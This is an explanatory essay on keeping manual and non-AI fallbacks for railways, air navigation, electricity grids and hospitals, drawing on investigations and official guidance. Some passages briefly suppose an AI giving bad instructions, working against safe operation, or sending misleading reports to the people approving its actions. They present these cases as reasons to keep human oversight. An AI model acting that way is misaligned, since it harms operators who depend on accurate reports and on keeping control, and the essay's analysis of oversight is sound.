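San Francisco kept its traffic lights when robotaxis arrived, but engineers have removed the signals on some railways, where drivers now follow a screen in the cab. Pilots also rely mainly on onboard equipment, which works out the aircraft's position from satellite signals, but the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has kept hundreds of older radio beacons on the ground in case those signals fail. Both networks use ordinary software and don't depend on AI, and signallers and air traffic controllers still direct the traffic.

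The choices probably differ partly because a train can stop on the track and wait for instructions, while an aircraft has to keep flying until it reaches a runway.

### A railway without signals

The Cambrian lines run from Shrewsbury, near the Welsh border, to Aberystwyth and Pwllheli on the coast. Network Rail, which owns the track, ran Britain's trial of the European Train Control System (ETCS) there and had the system fully in service by March 2011. The Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB) later investigated a failure on the lines, and its report, *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (2019), explains how the system works.

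The lines use level 2 of ETCS, which needs a few signs beside the track but no signals. A train needs a movement authority to move, which is permission to travel along a specified stretch of track. A signaller in the control centre at Machynlleth sets the train's route on a screen. A computer called the interlocking checks that the route is available and does not conflict with another. A second computer, the radio block centre, combines the checked route with the gradients, the speed limits and the train's position, and sends the authority to the train by radio. The driver sees the authority and the highest permitted speed on a display, and equipment on the train enforces the limit.

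People therefore decide more on this kind of railway than they would at a junction for driverless vehicles. But a train driver can no longer tell by looking out of the window whether it is safe to go.

The railway has a degraded mode. If staff have to switch off the equipment on a train, the display goes dark and the driver uses an ordinary speedometer, which the designers kept for this purpose. When the control centre cannot be trusted, signallers and drivers follow a set procedure of spoken and written instructions. A signaller must then deal with each train individually, which is manageable on a rural line where two signallers control all the traffic but would be much harder on a busy main line.

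Bringing back signals permanently would require construction work. Britain still has the skills and suppliers to do it because most of its network uses signals. Cambrian trains also run onto lines without ETCS, where their displays switch to miles per hour. The skills and suppliers will become scarcer as in-cab signalling spreads.

### Seven missing speed limits

In October 2017 the Cambrian Coast line had seven temporary speed limits, all near level crossings where people needed more time to see a train coming. On a conventional British line, signs beside the track mark a temporary limit, and magnets between the rails set off a warning in the cab. Cambrian drivers had only the display in the cab and a weekly notice that they were supposed to read.

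Just after 11 pm on 19 October, a train at Machynlleth requested a stretch of track that it had already released and that the radio block centre had since given to another train. The centre restarted itself after conflicts like this, 10 to 12 times a year. Each restart erased the temporary limits from its memory, and another computer had to send them again. This time that computer failed to send them, probably because its database was corrupted.

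The signallers' procedure required them to compare the limits on their screen with a printed list before letting trains move again. The screen was still showing data from before the restart. It displayed all seven limits, marked with green flags, and the button to resume service was active.

The first three trains ran along the coast the next morning without any driver reporting a problem. At about 10:02 the fourth went through a 30 km/h limit near Barmouth at about 80 km/h, but nobody was hurt. Its driver then told the signaller that the display was not showing the temporary limits, according to RAIB's interim report, *Loss of speed restrictions on the Cambrian line* (2018).

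This limit had been in place since 2014, so regular drivers had had three years to learn it, but only one of the four reported it missing. RAIB thought that railway staff might rely on the display so strongly that it overrode what they remembered from the weekly notices. The computer fault would not have affected a trackside sign, which would have given all four drivers something to compare with the display.

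Restoring normal service took most of the day. A technician restarted the computers several times without success and called the supplier's support engineer at about 11:51. By then, signallers and drivers were running the trains on spoken and written instructions. The technician then deleted the stored data and re-entered all the limits by hand, and the driver of a slow test train confirmed each one on the display. Normal service resumed at 15:50. The fallback worked for about four hours, but it began only after a driver noticed the problem.

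### A human check with the same fault

European rules allow ETCS no more than 2 × 10⁻⁹ dangerous failures per hour for each train, or one in 500 million hours of running. The computer that stored the temporary limits did not meet that standard by itself. Its supplier, Ansaldo STS, relied on the signallers' check to make up the difference.

An example with invented numbers shows what such a check can add. Suppose the computer fails to send the limits after one restart in 10,000, and signallers overlook one such failure in 100. If the two errors are independent, trains run without their limits after

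1/10,000 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000

of restarts. If the fault that stops the limits from reaching the trains also leaves the old ones on the signallers' screen, the signallers will miss it every time. The risk is then one in 10,000, as if nobody had checked.

At Machynlleth, the same part of the program sent the limits to the radio block centre and updated the signallers' screen. There were two small clues that it had failed. The green flags would all have reappeared together after the restart, instead of one at a time as usual, and an error message would have appeared briefly on a terminal in the equipment room, where nobody normally worked. The signallers did not have to watch the flags return, and neither their training nor the manual mentioned the message.

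Ansaldo STS was developing the same product for a high-speed line in eastern France. There it changed the radio block centre's memory so that the limits survived a restart and track maintenance staff did not have to be asked to check them each time. It could have made the same change in Wales, but thought this unnecessary because the signallers were already checking the limits.

Someone who approves an AI system's actions after reading a summary the system wrote is in much the same position as the signallers, however careful that person is.

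After the incident, staff had to enter every limit by hand and send out a test train whenever the radio block centre restarted. Network Rail later replaced these steps with a second, manual restart, during which staff check that the limits load and then verify them independently with a data logger. Maintenance staff check every day that the system is transmitting the limits, and a software update in March 2019 removed the cause of that type of restart. RAIB also wanted a technical solution so that signallers would no longer have to verify the limits. Stewart (2024) informed RAIB in *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* that the rail regulator had closed that recommendation in March 2024, more than six years after the incident.

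The investigation was difficult because staff had deleted the database while restoring the service, and little of the original design work could be found. Hitachi STS, which had taken over the supplier, had to build a replica in France and work out from the software how the system operated, even though it had been fully in service for less than seven years. An owner who wants to change or replace such a system could face the same problem.

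RAIB's chief inspector, Simon French, said that much of the experience with the Cambrian trial had been positive, although some incidents had disrupted services and a few had been potentially dangerous. One incident without injuries is a reason to give drivers and signallers some source of information other than the computer they are checking, but it is a poor argument for keeping signals everywhere.

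### Why the FAA kept its beacons

For decades, American air routes ran from one radio beacon to the next. The main type is the VOR (very high frequency omnidirectional range), whose signal pilots use to find their direction from the beacon. With the satellite-based Global Positioning System (GPS), aircraft can fly directly between any two points, and in 2006 the FAA began redesigning its routes around GPS.

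The beacons were expensive to keep. The FAA's *Proposed Provision of Navigation Services for the Next Generation Air Transportation System* (2011) counted 967, more than 80% of which were past their economic service life. Running them all cost over $110 million a year, or about $114,000 each, and replacing them all would have cost over $1 billion.

But the FAA did not want to rely on GPS alone. The government regularly ran tests that disrupted the signal in parts of the country, and radio interference caused other outages without warning. Commercial operators also needed a second way to navigate if GPS failed. The FAA therefore proposed keeping a smaller set of beacons, the "minimum operational network", as a backup. It initially saw the network partly as a temporary measure that would give aircraft owners time to buy new equipment, according to FAA's *VOR Minimum Operational Network (MON)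 Implementation* (2012).

The network makes two promises to a pilot who loses GPS over the contiguous United States:

- a nearly continuous beacon signal from 5,000 feet above the ground upwards;
- an airport within 100 nautical miles (185 km) where the pilot can make an instrument approach without GPS or radar.

The FAA's *Provision of Navigation Services for the Next Generation Air Transportation System* (2016) describes how planners chose which beacons to keep. They picked airports first, favouring those that needed the fewest beacons, and then added other beacons to fill gaps in coverage. They also kept most beacons in the western mountains, those serving flights arriving over the oceans, and those the military needed.

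The FAA could keep fewer beacons partly because it approved each one for use over a wider area. At 5,000 feet, the approved radius rose from 40 to 70 nautical miles, so each beacon can cover about three times as much ground ((70/40)² ≈ 3), except where hills or local restrictions reduce coverage. Pilots did not need new equipment, but the FAA had to send aircraft to test the signals.

Many airliners have a better backup. They can use distance measuring equipment (DME) to measure their distance from several ground stations at once. Distances from two stations narrow the aircraft's position to two possible points, and onboard motion sensors help it keep track of where it is. Crews can then keep flying direct routes without GPS. The FAA is adding about 123 stations to improve coverage, but does not expect to finish the work around busy airports until 2035.

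Many small aircraft have neither backup. Private aircraft with a GPS receiver that uses the FAA's correction signals do not have to carry any other means of navigation, so some may be unable to receive the beacons. In 2011 the FAA expected air traffic controllers to guide such aircraft if satellite navigation failed completely. Even if the FAA maintains the beacon network, these aircraft can use it only if their owners also maintain a receiver.

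### Money to remove beacons, and none to replace them

The 2012 plan was to cut the network to about 500 beacons by January 2020. By July 2025 the FAA had switched off 200 and planned to keep 594, according to its *Backup Navigation During a GPS Disruption* (2025). By April 2026 it had switched off 215, and Lawrence announced in *FAA Navigation Programs Update* (2026) that the programme would close in July because of limited funding and other priorities. The FAA still had more than 700 beacons to maintain.

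Removing a beacon costs money too, so a shortage of money has left some in place. For each removal, the FAA has to find every route and landing procedure that uses the beacon, ask for public comments, redesign the procedures and change the charts. Restoring a beacon later would mean doing much of this in reverse.

But it has not stopped them from wearing out. Lawrence describes most of the beacons as more than 30 years old and "becoming unsustainable", and the FAA has no contract for buying replacements. In 2025 it found two suppliers with suitable products but could not afford to develop a full replacement. Its other options include taking parts from some beacons to repair others. At the 2011 price, replacing 700 would cost more than $700 million. The yearly running cost of this reserve therefore left out the cost of replacing the beacons, which the FAA had put off.

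Radio beacon coverage already has gaps. The FAA's *Distribution of known areas of low-altitude VOR gaps in coverage* (2026), a proposal to the agency's charting group, explains that test flights had revealed weak coverage, the programme had ended early, and many beacons were out of service. Together, these problems made it too complicated for pilots to work out where they could rely on a signal. Lawrence's answer was to keep additional beacons to bring coverage close to what the FAA had promised.

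The proposal was to shade the gaps on pilots' charts. At the April meeting, some participants objected that shading would clutter the charts and that pilots might trust it instead of checking for recent outages. Several preferred to supply the data to pilots' tablets, according to the FAA's *Charting Group Minutes* (2026), and the group left the matter open. Tablets would be easier to keep up to date. But the FAA warns that a tablet can also lose its position when GPS fails, so a pilot might see where the gaps were without knowing how close the nearest one was.

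### Interference and a storm

The two main forms of GPS interference are jamming, which drowns out the satellite signal, and spoofing, which imitates it to make a receiver calculate a false position. Spoofing can be worse because the pilot may not realize that anything is wrong, whereas a blank screen makes it clear that another navigation aid is needed.

In July 2025 the FAA said that several recent events, including possible spoofing, had shown the need for a reserve. According to the 2026 charting proposal, airlines flying through parts of eastern Europe had experienced interference, and it will become more common in the United States as it gets easier to carry out. This is good evidence that a reserve is needed, but it does not show how well the American one would work if many pilots needed it on the same day.

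An upper-atmosphere storm in January 2026 was a more direct test of the backup for landing. The FAA's correction system makes GPS accurate enough to guide an aircraft down towards a runway. Between 19 and 21 January, the storm interrupted this precise guidance in the contiguous United States and Alaska, and on the last day vertical guidance failed across the whole area the system serves. Less precise satellite approaches still worked.

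The alternative for a precise landing is the instrument landing system, a set of radio transmitters at the runway. According to Lawrence, the United States had 1,290 basic approaches of this kind in March 2026 and 4,985 that use the corrected satellite signal, so many runways probably had no equally precise alternative during the storm. The FAA wants to remove some of the older systems from small airports, where most aircraft can use the satellite approaches. This is reasonable on an ordinary day, but in another storm more airports would lose precise guidance at the same time.

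### What pilots forget

A working beacon is little help to a pilot who has forgotten how to use it. The FAA tells pilots to practise beacon approaches without loading them into their GPS. A pilot who loads the approach follows the usual moving map and practises very little of what a GPS failure would require.

An older experiment suggests that thinking skills need this practice most. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Stephen Casner and colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly routine and unusual scenarios in a Boeing 747-400 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft by hand fairly well, even if they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks such as keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding what to do next and recognising a failed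 instrument. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse at these tasks.

This partly contradicts Bainbridge, who expected physical control skills to fade without use. It supports her other concern, that operators lose track of what is happening while a machine does the work. The experiment tested only sixteen pilots and did not follow them over time, so it cannot show how quickly their skills declined. But the weaker skills are the ones a pilot needs to fly from beacon to beacon, and practice at holding the controls would do little to maintain them.

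### Keeping every flight on the ground

On 13 November 2026, the FAA stopped departures from every US airport. A communications fault had affected all of its en-route centres, where controllers direct aircraft between airports (ABC News, *Nationwide ground stop lifted after more than 4 hours*, 2026). CBS News' *FAA lifts nationwide ground stop that disrupted thousands of flights* (2026) reported that the stop lasted about five hours. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and more than 10,000 were delayed, according to Konkel's *Legacy tech issue led to FAA’s nationwide ground stop* (2026).

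Officials blamed old equipment, not AI. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said ageing technology had become overloaded and asked Congress for billions of dollars to replace it, according to ABC News' *FAA ground stop live updates* (2026). Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin said there was no sign of a cyberattack, though the investigation was continuing. Sources told CBS News that a network update had caused a reboot and then a crash. Duffy and these sources may both be right, since an update can overload old equipment. If so, new equipment and a safer way of installing updates would both help.

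The beacons could not have kept normal traffic moving that day. They help pilots work out where they are, but controllers need communications to keep aircraft apart. The reserve for small aircraft without beacon receivers has the same weakness, because it depends on controllers being able to reach the pilots.

Stopping departures was sensible because an aircraft at the gate is safe and most passengers can wait a few hours. Crews already in the air still had to land, so even this fallback needed some working communications and navigation. A nationwide stop is also too disruptive to use often. This was only the second since the attacks of 11 September 2001, according to PBS News' *Thousands of flights canceled as airlines work to recover* (2026), and the other, in January 2023, followed the failure of a different FAA computer system. If GPS interference lasted for weeks over part of the country,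 grounding every flight there would cost far more than maintaining the beacons.

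## Running an electricity grid by hand

In November 2026 the FAA could keep aircraft at their gates for about five hours while engineers dealt with a communications fault. A grid operator cannot pause like that. Batteries and reservoirs store some electricity, but power stations have to produce most of it at the moment customers use it, so a person or a machine has to balance supply and demand around the clock.

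Grids relied on automatic equipment long before AI, and nobody could run a modern one entirely by hand. But crews in Ukraine have run parts of a grid for months without remote control, and operators in Spain and Portugal have restarted a grid after a total blackout.

### What people can do, and how fast

Transmission lines carry power across a country at high voltage, and distribution networks deliver it to homes and businesses. Both have substations with breakers, large switches that can cut off a line. Control-room staff watch the network and operate the breakers remotely through a computer system called SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition).

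In a transmission control room, staff compare demand with the forecast and tell power stations to produce more or less. They watch the voltage and the load on each line. Every few minutes, they use software to check that the grid would survive losing any one line or power station. They also approve each repair that requires switching a line off. Staff in distribution control rooms spend less time balancing supply and demand and more time switching lines on and off.

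Staff could do much of this by telephone if people at the power stations and substations read out their meters and carried out instructions, but some tasks have to be done too quickly for that.

| Task | Time available | Can people do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Disconnect a short circuit | about a tenth of a second | No |
| Stop a sudden fall in frequency | a few seconds | No |
| Adjust power stations to follow demand | minutes | Yes, by telephone, but less precisely |
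| Reconnect a line | minutes to hours | Yes, with a crew at the substation |
| Plan the next day's output and repairs | hours | Yes, with cruder calculations |

Frequency is the clearest example. Europe's alternating current runs at 50 cycles a second (50 Hz). When a large power station fails, the other generators slow down under the extra load and the frequency drops. It falls at first by roughly

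50 × L / (2H) Hz per second

where L is the share of generation lost and H, in seconds, is the energy stored in the spinning machines relative to their size. If a grid with H = 4 loses 5% of its generation, the frequency falls by 50 × 0.05 / 8 ≈ 0.3 Hz every second. With no response, it would reach 49 Hz in about three seconds, and at that point automatic equipment in continental Europe starts disconnecting customers. If H were 2, it would take half as long. A bigger night shift would make no difference, because nobody can work out what has failed and telephone another power station in three seconds.

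Running a grid by hand means running it without the central computers, while local devices, which can do much of their work without the control room, continue to clear faults and steady the frequency. An analyst at the cybersecurity training organisation SANS had seen many SCADA (remote monitoring and control) systems fail without any customer losing power, because a distribution network keeps supplying electricity until something changes its state, such as a breaker opening. By contrast, traffic at a junction for driverless vehicles would stop as soon as the system managing it failed.

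### Ukraine's crews and their trucks

On 23 December 2015, a cyberattack opened breakers at more than 50 substations belonging to three Ukrainian distribution companies and cut off about 225,000 customers. The companies could no longer close the breakers remotely. They took their SCADA systems offline, sent engineers to the substations, and restored power within six hours, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022).

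At the substations, field staff switched the equipment from automatic to manual and closed the breakers themselves. One company, Kyivoblenergo, lost 30 substations between 15:30 and 16:30, which cut power to 80,000 customers. It had reconnected all the substations and customers by 18:56, SANS reported.

Normal operation took far longer to return. *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*, a report by the US cybersecurity agency CISA based on interviews with the companies' staff, describes all three as working under "constrained operations" after power was restored. More than two months after the attack, they still could not operate the breakers remotely, and crews were running the substations by hand.

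Keeping one person at each of 50 substations around the clock would take 50 × 168 = 8,400 hours of work a week, or 210 people working 40-hour weeks, not counting cover for illness and holidays. The companies may have managed with fewer people by sending crews from one substation to another, but then each fault would have had to wait for a crew to arrive.

The Ukrainians had most of what a working fallback needs. Their substations still had Soviet-era manual controls, E&E News reported, and Suzanne Spaulding of the US Department of Homeland Security credited people who "got in trucks and knew where to go". Information was the weakest part, because the attack had also disrupted telephones, but a crew standing next to a breaker can see whether it is open. The companies were also lucky that the attack did little damage to the grid itself and that the transmission network supplying them was still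 live, so closing a breaker was enough to bring customers back.

### Whether a more automated grid could do the same

SANS praised the recovery but warned that utilities more reliant on automation might be unable to restore large parts of their networks by hand. Marty Edwards, who led the US government's response team for industrial cyberattacks, told E&E News that manual control was easier for a company with its staff in one small region than for one "scattered across multiple states".

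Tom Fanning, then head of the American utility Southern Company, was more confident and said the industry could run manually because "We used to do it." The industry did once run that way, but the workers with that experience may have retired.

Three American specialists, Michael Assante, Tim Roxey and Andy Bochman, proposed, as a compromise, adding more people and non-programmable backup controls to only the most vital parts of the grid. They recalled a worker called Fred, who slept at his substation and changed settings when told to. Cris Thomas, a security strategist, thought that pursuing manual control at the expense of cyberdefence would be "a step backward", and preferred better patches and more secure software. Those would make an attack less likely, but they would not help a utility that had to switch off a system for some other reason, such as an AI that had started giving bad instructions.

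The best evidence about American grids is more encouraging. In a joint study with the body that sets the grid's reliability standards, the US energy regulator FERC (2017) found that every participating utility could still carry out its plan for restoring power without SCADA or the software that analyses the grid. The utilities said the work would take longer, especially in the later stages and in steps that needed a lot of coordination. However, the study team assessed only plans and preparations, and a real blackout would be a harder test.

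### Restarting Spain and Portugal

Mainland Spain and Portugal lost power at 12:33 on 28 April 2025. ENTSO-E (2026), the association of Europe's transmission operators, published the findings of a 49-member expert panel the following March. The panel blamed many interacting factors, including oscillations, gaps in voltage control and generators that disconnected from the grid, but named none that involved AI.

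The cascade in the Iberian blackout took about 90 seconds, according to Digital Substation's *How a 90-Second Cascade Blacked Out the Iberian Peninsula*, so people had little time to intervene. The article also names protection settings among the root causes. A grid needs automatic protection, but badly chosen settings can disconnect equipment at the wrong moment and make a collapse worse.

After a local failure, such as the substation fire that darkened part of San Francisco, the grid next door is still live. Iberia's operators had to restart nearly everything, and most power stations cannot start without electricity for their own pumps, fans and controls. A restart from nothing is called a black start, and it generally proceeds in this order:

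1. Staff open breakers to divide the dead network into sections, so that the first power to return does not meet all the demand at once.
2. A few power stations that can start by themselves begin producing. Many of these are hydroelectric stations with a battery or a diesel generator. A neighbouring country can also send power across the border.
3. Operators connect a line, some customers and then another power station, and keep supply and demand matched as this "island" grows.
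4. When two islands have the same frequency and voltage and their cycles are in step, operators join them.
5. They reconnect the remaining customers in blocks.

By 15:30, about three hours after the collapse, Spain had eight islands running and could partly reconnect to the rest of Europe, according to Power Peak Digest, a trade publication that summarised the panel's earlier factual report. The first black-start attempts had failed, and some lines kept disconnecting. Portugal's transmission system was fully back at 00:22, almost 12 hours after the collapse, and Spain's at 04:00, after about 15 and a half hours. The UK Energy Research Centre's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) puts the wait for the last supplies at around 17 hours, probably because some local networks took longer to reconnect.

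People have most to do in steps 3 and 4, because small islands are fragile. Connecting a district that uses 20 megawatts (MW) adds less than 0.1% to the demand on a national grid carrying 25,000 MW. On an island producing 200 MW, the same district adds 10%, which could black it out. So operators have to decide which customers to connect and when, agree each step with the power stations, and try something else when a generator fails to start. Automatic equipment still holds the frequency steady between those decisions.

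Neither recovery tested the worst case, in which the grid is dead and its operators have also lost their control computers. Ukraine's distribution companies had lost remote control, but the grid that supplied them still had power. Iberia's operators had to restart a dead grid, which took more than half a day even though no attacker had wrecked their control computers. In FERC's study, which considered both problems together, the steps expected to be slowest were those needing the most coordination, which would include joining islands.

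Staff also get little practice. Digital Substation describes mandatory black-start tests, every three years or after significant changes to protection or voltage-control equipment, as critical to preventing another such incident. These tests would show whether a power station can start by itself, but they would give its staff little experience. If a station had five shift teams and only the team on duty took part, each team would practise about once in 15 years, and the teams not on duty would need a simulator.

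### What AI does on the grid in 2026

Both recoveries involved ordinary automation. AI now helps run grids too, and how hard it would be to remove depends on whether it makes forecasts, gives advice or operates equipment.

Forecasting is the easiest use of AI to give up. Before AI, operators had other ways to estimate demand and wind and solar output, and a worse forecast mainly costs money. Suppose a grid with 30,000 MW of demand keeps enough spare capacity to cover its usual forecasting error. If the error rose from 2% to 4% without AI, the operator would have to keep 1,200 MW in reserve instead of 600 MW, which is expensive but keeps customers supplied.

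At the next step up, AI advises operators. Joint guidance published by CISA and the Australian Signals Directorate in December 2025 lists established and potential uses, including spotting early signs of equipment problems, predicting when a machine will need maintenance and recommending actions to operators. In its worked example, a model warns of generator failures 30 days ahead and staff decide what to do. Equipment makers are also building in models that predict how a grid's frequency will behave. Operators can ignore advice as long as they still know how to judge it, but if they approve every recommendation without checking, the AI is in practice making the decisions.

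AI has a narrower role in direct control. The guidance says that some modern local controllers run small, pre-trained models for tasks such as balancing loads or keeping equipment in a known safe state. It places large language models, the kind behind chatbots, mostly in business systems, and says they "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions for industrial equipment. The guidance does not measure how many utilities use each kind, and AI may have moved further into control since it was published. Utilities should still look first at the AI in their controllers, because a controller that acts within seconds needs another automatic controller as its fallback.

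### What governments now advise

In May 2025, CISA, the FBI, the US Department of Energy and the Environmental Protection Agency advised owners of critical infrastructure to "practice and maintain" the ability to run their equipment manually. Their guidance, *Primary Mitigations to Reduce Cyber Threats to Operational Technology*, also recommends routine tests of backup software, standby systems and islanding, which means running part of a network separately from the rest.

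The December 2025 guidance, from nine agencies in seven countries, applied similar thinking to AI. It warns that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails, and suggests training them to check its output against other evidence, such as voltage readings or the sound and feel of a machine. It also recommends:

- limiting AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved;
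- setting thresholds at which a system returns to non-AI control;
- having every AI-enabled process fall back to traditional automation or to manual operation;
- agreeing with suppliers when the operator can switch AI features off.

The third item matters most for a grid. People can't take over a task that has to be done in a tenth of a second, so the utility has to keep the ordinary controller installed and maintained after the AI takes over its work. The guidance also warns that where AI controls equipment directly, a problem can escalate before operators notice it. Having a person approve each action would help with slower decisions but would defeat the purpose of automatic control for the fastest ones.

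In May 2026, CISA launched CI Fortify, based on an Australian model, to prepare for longer emergencies. CISA wants operators to be able to disconnect vital systems from outside networks and keep delivering essential services "for weeks to months", Cybersecurity Dive reported. It also wants them to practise replacing damaged systems or switching to manual operation. Ukraine ran substations by hand for two months, which suggests that this is a realistic period to plan for.

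In a more detailed guide published on 28 July, the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) and its partners advise operators to first identify the systems and networks that their essential service cannot run without. They then advise identifying critical customers, such as military sites and other essential services, and setting a target for power supply based on those customers' needs. In the guide's example, a fictional transmission company isolates itself in five steps, blocking first remote workers, then remote access from its own premises, then all links between its office and control networks, then its less important links with other operators, and finally everything else. The centre and its partners warn that isolation will trigger manual processes, and that utilities will compete for the same suppliers and repair specialists in a crisis. They recommend keeping a paper copy of the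 plan and testing the isolation of all vital systems, because testing only some may miss a dependency.

These tests could also show whether a utility can manage without AI. Many AI models run in a supplier's data centre, and the guide tells operators to include cloud services when they map the connections they may have to cut. If a control room depends on such a model, its staff would find out as soon as they disconnected. But a model inside the isolated network would keep running, so the utility would have to switch it off separately.

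After the Ukrainian attack, CISA advised companies to make contingency plans that assume the control system is "actively working counter to" safe operation. The advice was meant for attacks by hackers, but it applies equally well to a misbehaving AI. Under that assumption, a fallback can't depend on the AI's own reports of what the grid is doing.

All of this is advice, and much of it costs money that a utility may prefer to spend on new equipment. CISA has begun pilot assessments of how well individual operators could run in isolation. Its regional offices, which do much of that work, have lost many staff to layoffs, retirements and forced relocations, although the government has approved 329 new hires across the agency.

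### How long cheap correction will last

Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky argue in *Load-Bearing* (2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, that utilities should put safeguards in place now, before changes in AI models and their deeper integration make going back "difficult and prohibitively costly". They describe AI as becoming essential to managing the energy grid and expect it to displace workers gradually, which would leave fewer opportunities for people to step in or reverse course. They think the current wave of investment can support the extra expense, but that "the window of time is limited".

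AI also depends on the infrastructure it coordinates, because it needs electricity, water and telecommunications. This could become a serious problem in a black start. If operators needed a remote AI to reconnect the islands, they would need a working data centre and a working connection to it before they had restored the grid that normally powers both. Backup generators would help only until their fuel ran out.

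The paper compares AI with the internet. Utilities began connecting their systems to the internet in the 1990s and have struggled with cyber threats ever since. The comparison is good because CI Fortify now asks utilities to add ways of disconnecting that would probably have been cheaper to include from the start. But it does not show how many years are left, and that number probably varies by use of AI. A utility that keeps an older forecasting method, for example, can drop an AI forecasting tool at almost any time.

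Substations and crews are harder to replace. The manual controls that Ukraine's crews used in 2015 dated from before 1991, so old equipment can provide a fallback for decades if nobody removes it. Keeping such controls may cost a utility little when it refurbishes a substation. Adding them to hundreds of finished substations would cost far more, and the utility would still have to find people who knew how to use them.

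## Hospitals without their computers and doctors without their AI

Ukraine's repair crews could restore power by hand because their substations still had manual controls. Hospitals use their computers largely to pass information between people, such as which patient is in which bed, what a blood test found and who is due for surgery. If those computers fail, doctors and nurses are as capable as before but can't get the information they need. A doctor who has come to rely on AI to spot disease may have all the information but be less able to recognise disease without the AI.

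The computer systems that Ireland's health service lost in 2021 were ordinary ones, such as patient records and email. The evidence on doctors' skills does concern AI in everyday use, but most of it comes from a few studies of one procedure.

### Ireland's health service switches off

On 14 May 2021, criminals set off ransomware in the network of the Health Service Executive (HSE), which runs Ireland's public health services and has more than 130,000 staff and 54 acute hospitals. Ransomware scrambles files so that attackers can demand money. The attackers had been inside the network for eight weeks, since someone opened a spreadsheet attached to an email. According to the official review, PwC's *Conti cyber attack on the HSE* (2021), hospitals reported the first scrambled systems at 2:50 am. The HSE then shut down all its computer systems and disconnected the network from the internet to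 contain the attack. Its managers later estimated that the attackers had scrambled 80% of the systems.

The HSE switched everything off within hours, but it had never planned how to work afterwards. Its emergency plans covered storms, pandemics, serious accidents and terrorism, which bring in extra patients, and assumed the computers would keep working. Some hospital staff told PwC that the HSE had cut off national systems without considering which local services depended on them. The HSE probably had no time to check that night, but it could have listed the dependencies beforehand.

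### What paper could carry

Doctors and nurses went back to pen and paper for patients' notes. Email and networked telephones were also down, so staff used mobile phones, old analogue lines, fax machines and face-to-face meetings. They gave many patients temporary record numbers so that treatment could continue.

Staff could record new information on paper, but they could not retrieve the records locked in the computers. Staff in community clinics could not see which patients had appointments, how to contact them or what treatment they were having. The Stack reported that 31 of the country's 54 acute hospitals cancelled at least some outpatient services, ranging from surgery to radiotherapy.

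Radiotherapy stopped at five HSE centres because the machines shape and aim their beams according to digital plans, which nobody can carry out by hand. Laboratories and X-ray departments also suffered badly, because they had lost the systems that pass results and images to the wards. Suppose a laboratory produces 3,000 results a day, and telephoning each one to a ward takes two minutes of staff time at each end. That comes to 3,000 × 4 ÷ 60 = 200 hours of work a day, or 25 people on eight-hour shifts. A hospital without that many spare staff has to cut back to urgent tests.

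The HSE's chief executive, Paul Reid, said there was no indication that any patient had died because of the attack, according to The Irish Times' *Opening of email attachment led to HSE cyber attack, report finds*. This is reassuring about immediate deaths but is weaker evidence about slower harm, because a cancer found two months late might not kill the patient for years, and nobody could then trace the death to a cancelled scan. Detecting such harm would require comparing patients of the affected hospitals with similar patients elsewhere.

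### A hundred and thirty days

The Irish government refused to pay a ransom, but on 20 May the attackers posted a link to the decryption key anyway. PwC thought that without the key, recovery would probably have taken considerably longer and the HSE might have lost a lot of data, since it copied its backups to offline tape only periodically. Even with the key, only about half of the applications were working a month after the attack. By 21 September the HSE had restored 1,075 of the 1,087 applications. Recovery took 130 days, compared with an average of 70, according to the Comptroller and Auditor General's *Financial impact of cyber security attack* (2022).

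Poor preparation caused some of the delay. The HSE had no list of the clinical systems to restore first, so the early work followed technical priorities, and it did not formally put patient care first until the eleventh day. Some hospitals had plans for working through a computer failure but could not read them, because the plans were stored on computers and had not been printed. Clinical indemnity protects staff if a patient makes a claim against them. Doctors, nurses and midwives needed it from the first morning, because they were improvising with much less information than usual, but they had to wait a week for the HSE to provide it.

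When the computers came back, staff had to match the temporary record numbers with patients' existing records and type in what they had written by hand. They were still doing this when PwC reported in December. A fallback that creates a second set of records therefore leaves work to do after the normal system returns, and every day on paper adds to it.

### Practice that nobody had planned

PwC judged that the services best able to carry on were arguably those that still relied on paper records. Staff in those services did not have to recall an old procedure because they were still using it. Ireland therefore had some staff who could work on paper, but only because parts of its health service had been slow to modernise.

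The reserve of staff who can work on paper will shrink as more services go digital. PwC wanted the HSE to modernise, with more resilient systems, and there are good reasons to do so, since paper gets lost and only one person can read it at a time. But a nurse who trains in a fully digital hospital may never fill in a paper drug chart. Bainbridge noticed the same problem in automated plants, which depended on the skills of people who had once run them by hand.

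Experience of earlier emergencies helped. The HSE's national crisis team met at 8:30 on the morning of the attack, following routines developed during the COVID-19 pandemic. After previous computer failures, the HSE had also made its public website less dependent on its own network, so it could still publish information there. But these successes were mostly in management and communications. PwC found no sign that the national team had ever rehearsed losing its critical systems, and the army had to help set up a command centre.

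PwC recommended printed plans, workarounds that could last several weeks, and yearly exercises that include the loss of vital systems. The evidence for such exercises is indirect. An exercise would almost certainly have revealed that the plans had not been printed and that some hospitals had no list of whom to call. It is harder to know whether exercises also make patients safer, because that would require comparing hospitals that had practised with similar ones that had not.

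### Four Polish clinics on their days without AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the large bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and usually removes any found. AI can analyze the video and mark suspicious spots on the screen. The standard measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

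Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI at the end of 2021. The centres were in a trial that turned the AI on automatically on some days and left it off on others. The study compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The 19 doctors were all experts who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Their detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648). The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation.

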